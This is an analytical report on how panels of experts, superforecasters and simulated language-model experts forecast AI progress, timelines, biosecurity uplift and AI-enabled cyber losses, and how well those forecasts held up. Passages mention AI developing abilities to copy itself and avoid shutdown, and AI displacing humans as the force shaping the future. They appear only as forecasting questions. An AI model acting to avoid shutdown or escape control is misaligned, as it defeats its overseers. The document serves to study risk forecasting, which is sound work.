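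The three forecasts that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% to each. Another weakness is that OpenAI both built the models and assigned the ratings, so the questions were partly about company policy, as the disappearance of the fourth category showed.

Many respondents argued that AI would struggle to help an expert develop a truly new biological threat, and they seem to have been right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of high risk by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. The respondents did not expect that, and Epoch AI judges that it happened by the end of the year.

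Experts made the same mistake in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. Epoch AI summarises the result as superforecasters and biology experts "drastically underestimating uplift", meaning the help that AI gives. Expertise in biology may have been less useful here than recent experience of what the models could do. An organiser who wants to estimate AI's effect on a field needs both people who know the field and people who test the models.

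### Researchers' dates from 2016

The XPT and the AI Digest survey cover only a few years. A 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a series of milestones, and their answers have had longer to come true. The researchers answered once, without feedback, and gave forecasts at 10%, 50% and 90% probability.

An analyst later scored these forecasts and found an average Brier score of 0.21. That is a little better than answering 50% every time, and clearly better than the 0.36 expected from assigning the three probabilities at random.

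The analyst also tested whether the researchers' dates were consistently too early or too late by shifting all of them. The researchers' score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to take two-thirds as long. So the researchers' forecasts had no large bias towards early or late dates over the period the score covers, unlike the forecasts on the XPT's benchmark questions.

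The two results can both be true because the 2016 milestones covered many different abilities, so early arrivals could offset late ones, whereas the XPT's four AI questions mostly concerned language models and mathematics. The average error can also be near zero even if the errors on individual milestones are large. A score of 0.21 would have given little reassurance to a company that needed a forecast for one particular ability.

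### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

If the XPT's discussions were too thin, a longer and more focused one might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls, about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

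The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
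| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimates moved towards the skeptics', but arguments may have had little to do with it. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited the greater attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. If the organisers hadn't asked for reasons, they might have counted this as persuasion.

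Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. They also agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. They disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. Asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450.

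Some of the gap came from the groups extrapolating from different historical patterns. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Two analysts who fit METR's trend to different periods make a similar choice on a smaller scale, but they can check their fits against next year's models.

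The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. In a typical strong crux described by Jhrosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant currently puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of the crux event at 20%. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average to the current estimate (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). Participants therefore know in advance how far each outcome would move them, but they can't know the direction until the question resolves.

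One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

The two groups' forecasts are hard to combine. The simple mean of their final medians is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which averages on a log scale, is about 1.5%. The choice of formula changes the answer far more than eight weeks of discussion did, and neither number matches what anyone on the panel believed. As with any split panel, the organiser should report the two groups separately.

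Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Jhrosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, though they say some might simply follow their friends.

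## Panel estimates inside AI timeline models

Participants in the XPT forecast training budgets, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms, three quantities that models of when transformative AI will arrive also need. Transformative AI means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and the XPT's organisers defined it by world output in some year exceeding the previous record by more than 15%. An analyst can therefore replace a modeller's extrapolations with the panel's medians and see how far the date moves. Hadshar did this with the best-known timeline model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and the model's median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

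### Compute required and compute affordable

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the biological anchors model in 2020. It compares the compute (the number of calculations) needed to train a transformative AI with the compute a developer could afford each year. Cotra estimated the requirement from four biological quantities: the computing power of the human brain, the computation a person's brain does over a lifetime, the computation done over the whole of evolution, and the information in the human genome. These give very different answers, so the model expresses the requirement as a probability distribution. Affordable compute is the largest training budget multiplied by the calculations a dollar buys, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that developers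 could afford by then. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, makes the same comparison but estimates the requirement from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a language model and the model's prediction error. Epoch AI used them to estimate how much compute would make a model's writing very hard to tell from a person's, even over a long text. The default inputs extend past trends in budgets, hardware and algorithms, and give a median date of 2036. Epoch AI presented this date as the result of a well-informed extrapolation, not as its staff's overall view.

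### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

The XPT had no question about how much compute transformative AI needs, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for it and replaced only the inputs that determine when developers can afford that compute. Each of the three XPT questions involved had answers from 31 or 32 superforecasters.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ in 2024 |
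| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With Cotra's own inputs, the chance that the required compute is affordable by 2050 is about 46%. Her overall median for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, the chance falls to about 20% by 2050 and reaches only 60% by 2100. Hadshar translated this into a median date of about 2090, though another of her posts gives about 2080.

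Hadshar also ran the model with the extremes of the superforecasters' ranges, using the group medians of their 5th and 95th percentile estimates. The fastest plausible values gave a 32% chance by 2050 and a median date of about 2065, while the slowest gave a 7% chance and a median date after 2100. Even the panel's fastest values gave a later date for affordable compute than Cotra's estimate.

Some of the gap comes from the questions. The XPT asked for the retail price of a widely used chip, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a half to a third as much. This discount accounts for most of the difference in starting estimates of calculations per dollar. The algorithm question was about image recognition, a narrow task on which Cotra expected faster progress than on anything transformative. Organisers who plan to use a panel's answers in a model can avoid such mismatches by copying the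 model's definitions into the questions.

### How slow spending growth moved the date

The growth of training budgets made the largest difference to the result. The superforecasters' estimates start at $35 million in 2024 and double every 8.4 years, so the most expensive training run costs about $300 million in 2050. Cotra's start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every 2.5 years, which would bring the cost to about $1 trillion in 2050. But she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output, using the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a guide, and assumed that output would grow 3% a year. US output was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the cap in 2050 is roughly $0.5 trillion, about 1,700 times the superforecasters' figure.

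The superforecasters' budget for 2050 is 10.7 doublings lower than Cotra's. The slower fall in chip prices that they forecast, together with the lower starting point, subtracts another 6 doublings. Their faster algorithmic progress would add back between 3 and 8 if it continued until 2050, but they forecast it only to 2030.

The growth rate matters much more than the starting level. If the panel had started from a more accurate $60 million in 2023 but kept the 8.4-year doubling time, the budget in 2050 would be about $560 million. If it had kept the $35 million start but used Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time, the budget would be $47 billion.

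Hadshar derived the 8.4-year figure from the superforecasters' median answers for 2024 and 2050, and no superforecaster gave it directly. A panelist who answers $300 million for 2050 may not notice that this implies growth of about 9% a year, far slower than the doubling about every six months that recent analysis had found in the cost of the largest training runs. An organiser could show each panelist the growth rate that their two answers imply and ask whether they believe it.

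According to their written reasons, many teams multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. They noted that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that developers were running short of text to train on. One team expected that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had released that year. Teams with high estimates started, as Cotra did, from what large companies could afford.

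### What had already gone wrong by 2023

Within a year of the tournament, Hadshar checked the inputs against Epoch AI's estimates. Calculations per dollar had already passed both Cotra's forecast for 2025 and the superforecasters' for 2024, and were outside the superforecasters' 90% range, so Cotra's higher forecast was certain to be closer. Some panelists had used outdated prices and so had unknowingly predicted that computing would be more expensive in the future than it already was.

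The superforecasters' estimate of $35 million for 2024 was too low, as the cost of GPT-4 had already shown. Cotra's starting point of $1 billion in 2025 looks too high, because reaching it from Epoch AI's estimate of about $60 million for 2023 would take fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI assumes growth of between 34% and 91% a year in its model. At those rates, the cost reaches about $110 million to $220 million in 2025 and passes $300 million, the superforecasters' figure for 2050, between 2025 and 2029, more than 20 years early. It reaches $1 billion in 2027 at the earliest, roughly two years later than Cotra assumed.

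### The same panel in Epoch AI's model

Hadshar repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach, this time including the experts' medians. Most of these experts specialised in AI or in long-run risks in general, and about a third worked in other fields. The table gives 80% intervals for Epoch AI and 90% intervals for the XPT, so it understates the disagreement.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
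|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The model draws random values, so these outputs are averages of five runs. The experts' starting budget was the same as Epoch AI's, but their date is 16 years later. Growth in spending was again the largest cause of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

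The superforecasters' estimate of algorithmic progress shortens the timeline in Cotra's model and lengthens it in Epoch AI's. Their 1.6-year halving time is faster than Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years but slower than the trends Epoch AI extended in 2023. Epoch AI also had research published after the tournament closed, so the comparison is partly between older and newer data. This is a practical drawback of panel inputs, since an analyst can refit a trend in an afternoon, but the XPT's participants stopped updating in October 2022.

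### Asking for the conclusion instead of the inputs

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants directly about transformative AI. The answers were far below what their own inputs implied.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Asked outright | 3.75% | 16% |
| Their inputs in Cotra's model | about 35% | – |
| Their inputs in the Direct Approach | 53% | 65% |

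The answers of 3.75% and 35% can be consistent, because Cotra's model estimates when the compute becomes affordable, and a superforecaster may think that compute is not enough. Assuming transformative AI cannot arrive before the compute is affordable, the two answers imply that it has about a one in nine chance of arriving by 2070 if the compute is affordable by then. The participants also did not choose the distribution of required compute, and Hadshar doubts that they would have accepted it.

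The definition also sets a high bar. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. So most of them apparently thought AI could replace human workers without world output growing by 15% in any year. Slow adoption, regulation or a preference for human workers in some jobs might hold growth back.

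But some of the answers contradict one another. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15% in some year was 3% before 2100 but 3.75% before 2070. The experts' medians were 10% and 16%. An event cannot be more likely by the earlier date, and the medians would have been consistent if each person's answers had been, so at least some respondents must have contradicted themselves. In the same survey, 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

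The survey offered no prizes and involved no discussion, and 78 superforecasters answered it, more than twice as many as had forecast the inputs. Differences in who answered do not explain the gap, because the input forecasts from those who also took the survey give the same 35%. Respondents may have taken less care over the survey, which may explain part of the gap. A person asked for the chance of something unprecedented can answer "a few per cent" without working anything out, whereas a person forecasting training budgets can start from their current value and history.

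The inputs may deserve more trust than the outright answer, because participants knew more about chip prices than about economic transformations, and others can check the inputs within a few years. However, the outright answer can reflect obstacles that the model omits. Neither is a safe choice here, because the inputs that anyone could check had turned out too low, and correcting them would widen the gap. It would have been better to run the model between rounds, show each superforecaster the resulting 35%, and ask whether they wanted to change the inputs, the model or the outright answer of 3.75%. The organisers could not have done this with the Direct Approach, which came out after the tournament.

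### A three-hour panel on government-led AI

Timeline models leave out questions for which there is no trend to extend, such as whether the US government will be in charge when AI starts to speed up its own development. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked a panel this question using the IDEA protocol and describes the workshop in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*.

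The organisers invited 26 people and 11 came, six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. The organisers asked them how likely it was that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times faster, assuming that someone develops that system in the United States by the end of 2035. The government had to control both when training starts and stops and how the finished system is used, so a company that merely sold its system to the Pentagon would not count.

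The three-hour online session followed the usual IDEA steps, with short calibration training at the start and a review of historical data before the discussion. The data covered 35 American innovations in five groups. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of past AI developments.

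The average final estimate was 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. The policy specialists averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. If participants had given all five historical groups equal weight, the organisers' formula would have produced 59%. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing the history, but only slightly, because several expected the government to move too slowly or to leave the work to companies.

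The workshop changed estimates little on average, according to the individual records. The organisers concluded that it changed few minds, but they based this on how closely first estimates predicted final ones (R² = 0.9). The individual records are better evidence, because R² would have been 1 even if everyone had raised their estimate by ten points. The average width of the ranges rose slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 points.

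Discussion did correct one misunderstanding. The panel also estimated the chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project, assuming one existed. Several participants had missed that assumption, so they first answered a different question. A survey without a second round would have included those answers in its average.

The 34% is an average over the dates when the panel expected the system to arrive, which the panel did not state. Four participants argued that if the system came within a few years, the government would not have time to organise a project, so a modeller who expects an early date should use a lower number. Asking separately about arrival by 2028, by 2031 and by 2035 would have solved this.

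### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

Panels can also connect a trend to its consequences. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) did this for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They used the method described earlier, multiplying attackers, attempts, success rates and damage. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine joined a two-round IDEA panel on one scenario, in which a moderately skilled criminal group attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware.

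The researchers showed the panel five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, rather than asking about "better AI". For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the attackers' AI could solve and estimated a factor in the risk model, such as the number of attacks per group per year. With ten factors and five tasks, they made 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. An analyst can then enter the score of any new AI model and get a new estimate of losses without reconvening the panel.

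The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who know that their peers disagree arguably should. The correlation was 0.8 in some cases but as low as 0.08 in others.

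The method also cannot measure further progress once an AI solves every task on both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues picked benchmarks where AIs still had room to improve, taking the best score on Cybench as 55%, but by the end of 2025 the best score was 82%. A panel that maps scores to harm has to meet again whenever AIs solve every task on its benchmark, unless the organisers include tasks that no current AI can attempt.

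They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which is sensible because the total is calculated by multiplying estimates, including the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage. If each of these three is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of eight.

### Panels of language models

SaferAI had nine scenarios, and nine specialists needed weeks to make fifty estimates for one of them. For the rest, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and instructed it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They could compare its estimates with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the total increase in risk was also lower, in places by more than a factor of ten. It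 sometimes gave a smaller increase for a harder task, which is inconsistent because an AI that could do the harder task was assumed to be able to do all the easier ones.

The human estimates could themselves be wrong, so the language model's may have been more accurate. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. It gave five of them the results of various AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, left one result out and asked them to estimate it. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the errors averaged 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. Hiding the names of the agents and benchmarks eliminated this advantage on two benchmarks and reduced it on the third, so the models were using knowledge about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

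Filling a gap in a table is easier than forecasting. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the missing agent had beaten every agent in the table. Anyone extending a capability trend to the next model faces the same situation.

Lorenz and Fritz then used AI panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated the chance that attackers with AI of a given ability would succeed in developing malware. The two panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was 5.0 points from one of them, and Opus 4.1's was 12.8 points from the same one. Disagreement among human experts limits how closely a model can be expected to match them, so this level of agreement is about as good as the test can show.

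In the second study, SaferAI's ransomware panel, the simulated experts again came close to the human estimates for probabilities but not for counts. They also put ransom payments below the level for attackers without AI. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. The simulated experts' written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the two figures to get $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

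The third study covered ice sheets and sea level. For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 millimetres of sea-level rise, while both language models gave about 65. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, simulated panels matched people best close to a known starting value and worst on distant dates and open-ended quantities, and a forecast of AI time horizons several years ahead involves both.

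A simulated panel is also much less diverse than it looks. In the ransomware study, before the models exchanged views, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the models read a summary of one another's reasons, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5, while the gap between models hardly changed, at 4.4. This means that r in the error formula is close to 1 between personas, so adding more of them removes almost no error. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the spread of the first-round estimates or by the disagreement between models.

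Such panels may be mainly useful as rehearsals. They cost little, and an organiser who runs one before inviting specialists could find a badly worded question, like the one about ransoms, in an afternoon.

### Modellers who weigh their own extrapolations

Most people who publish AI timelines don't convene a panel. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on its authors' judgment at every stage of its model. The model's predecessor, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), also used outside forecasters. It estimated when AI would do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, much faster and more cheaply, by adding up the time needed to cross a series of gaps between a benchmark and real work. The median was 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's, and 2032 with those of professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch.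 The forecasters allowed 18 months for AI to become able to work without ready-made tests or feedback, while Lifland allowed 6 and Jurkovic 3.

In this model, the outsiders' inputs delayed the date by four or five years, a much smaller effect than the XPT had in the other two models. The structure of a model can matter as much as its inputs. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a mistake in their code that had moved the median by about nine months, which a panel estimating only the inputs would not have caught.

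*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the group's August 2026 model, which predicts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model separately extrapolates the company's revenue, METR's time horizon, and how much AI speeds up the company's programmers. Each author gives each extrapolation a weight, and the model mixes the three distributions in those proportions. The programmer speed-up gets the most weight.

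The model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the required speed-up in spring 2028. None of his three estimates is a measurement of the kind METR makes. For the current speed-up, he weighed a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, against a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from 1.2, the wait is 33 months, and starting from 4, it is 13. For the doubling time, the staff surveys suggested about three and a half months, but he chose five, partly out of deference to two other researchers.

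The authors were surprised that all three extrapolations gave similar dates, and took this as some evidence that the forecast was robust. They also conceded that they might have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views. Both points are fair, since the three methods use different data but the same people chose the values for each. All three also depend on the same estimate of how fast AI capability is growing. For revenue, the authors assumed growth of five to seven times a year, even though Anthropic's had been growing tenfold, because they expected a slowdown soon.

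After the mixing, the forecasters apply their own judgment again. Eli Lifland moved his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier. The AI Futures Project publishes each change with its author's name and reason, so readers can see how each person changed the model's output, which few Delphi reports allow. However, the forecasters work together, know each other's views and sometimes defer to them, so their three forecasts are far from independent.

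An earlier version relied on the time horizon alone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move that version's date from 2028 to 2049. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had already said that only some of the values were based on data and that the rest were "intuitive guesses". It would be reasonable to ask a panel about that parameter, but the panel would have little evidence to use, since nobody has watched a time horizon grow from hours to years.

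Cotra has also adjusted trends by judgment. In January 2026 she forecast that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20, but she went higher in case recent growth was faster. By March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, so her upward adjustment was apparently too small.

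The AI Futures authors' dates moved a good deal during the year. In April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 after new METR data and revisions to his own inputs, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up and attributed this mostly to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then reported that the whole group expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

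Most of the evidence behind METR's estimate is not public. Anthropic redacted the most important parts, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found the report was "missing too much". An outside panel could question the step from METR's estimate to a date in 2027, but to judge the estimate itself, its members would have to decide how far to trust the four METR researchers who saw the data.

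## Repeated AI panels while progress sped up

The Forecasting Research Institute began its monthly surveys of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. AI progress seems to have sped up within months, so LEAP has forecasts from before and during the probable change in trend. They show how well several hundred informed people kept up with faster progress, but not how a Delphi or a nominal group would have done, because the published figures come from panelists' individual answers.

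### How strong the evidence of a speed-up is

The first public hints came from METR's time horizons. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228. Most models' new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals, but the trend changed a little, so some of the recent steepness may come from the new tasks. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Progress on real work may also have been slower, as Naam argues from OpenAI's internal figures.

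Stronger evidence came in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. Their best-known figure is the 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of benchmark scores. Overall, they thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The blogger Zvi quotes these passages at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

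Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up considerably. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the growth rate had not changed. Most outside forecasters could rely only on the public models.

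METR also listed reasons for doubt. The index of benchmark scores covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. The assessment covers only one company.

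METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. On the simplest reading, if the growth rate doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. But METR called the 80% figure very uncertain. Its researchers gave little weight to the most dramatic estimate, from a Slack poll in which Anthropic staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because staff had answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the company's.

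The same month, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of its models on OpenAI's own code. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major mathematical results. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

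This is a clear break in one curve, but the curve is a poor guide to capability. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Time horizons doubled many times over those years, because training models to reason in writing makes them much more capable without lowering this loss. Zvi also mentions that a change in how OpenAI splits text into units may have distorted the curve, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries its shape is an artefact of measurement.

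The two companies also give different explanations. OpenAI attributes its 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. A panelist who correctly predicted that AI would speed up AI research could therefore have forecast Anthropic's acceleration for the right reason but OpenAI's mostly by luck.

Total growth can also speed up while each component keeps growing at the same rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue increased. Suppose one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while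 another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A panel that forecast each company separately could predict this acceleration, but a line fitted to the total would miss it.

### Who answers LEAP's questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI researchers, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Experts' written reasons averaged 92 words.

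Panelists express their uncertainty about most quantities by giving a median and 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation in forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. A user who looked only at the spread of medians would miss about half of the uncertainty.

The institute recruited from several professions, as Rowe and Wright would advise. Individual experts disagreed widely, but the median answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were similar, and the differences between these groups were rarely statistically significant. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029.

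One early question had the same fault as AI Digest's revenue question. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. Panelists saw a current figure of 2%, from an early version of a working paper. A later version put the range at 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The 18% forecast implied ninefold growth from the figure panelists saw, but only a little more than fourfold growth from the revised one. It is impossible to tell whether panelists would have kept the 18% forecast or the ninefold growth if they had seen the revised figure.

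### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

The fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

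The set has only 15 problems, though, so 33% means five solved. According to a comment on the institute's post, each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The median forecast for 2026, 14%, was about two problems. The forecast was too low, but on a test this small, solving a few more problems can look like several years of progress.

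In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The best value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

The table converts each median into a doubling time over the 255 days from the survey's opening to the end of the year. It also shows METR's three trend lines, extended from the same starting point of 1.5 hours. METR fitted those lines to 50% horizons, but finds very similar trends at 80%.

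| Forecast | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public's median | 255 days | 3.0 hours |
| Experts' median | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters' median | 209 days | 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

All three groups' median forecasts were below even the slowest trend line. This comparison understates the gap, because the model with the 1.5-hour horizon came out before the survey opened. Counting from the model's release would make the doubling times implied by the forecasts longer.

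On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That was already about 90% of the growth, in doublings, that the median expert had expected by the end of December. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours would be exactly right only if progress slowed to a doubling time of almost five years for the rest of the year. Companies have since released stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the year's longest horizon will probably exceed all three medians.

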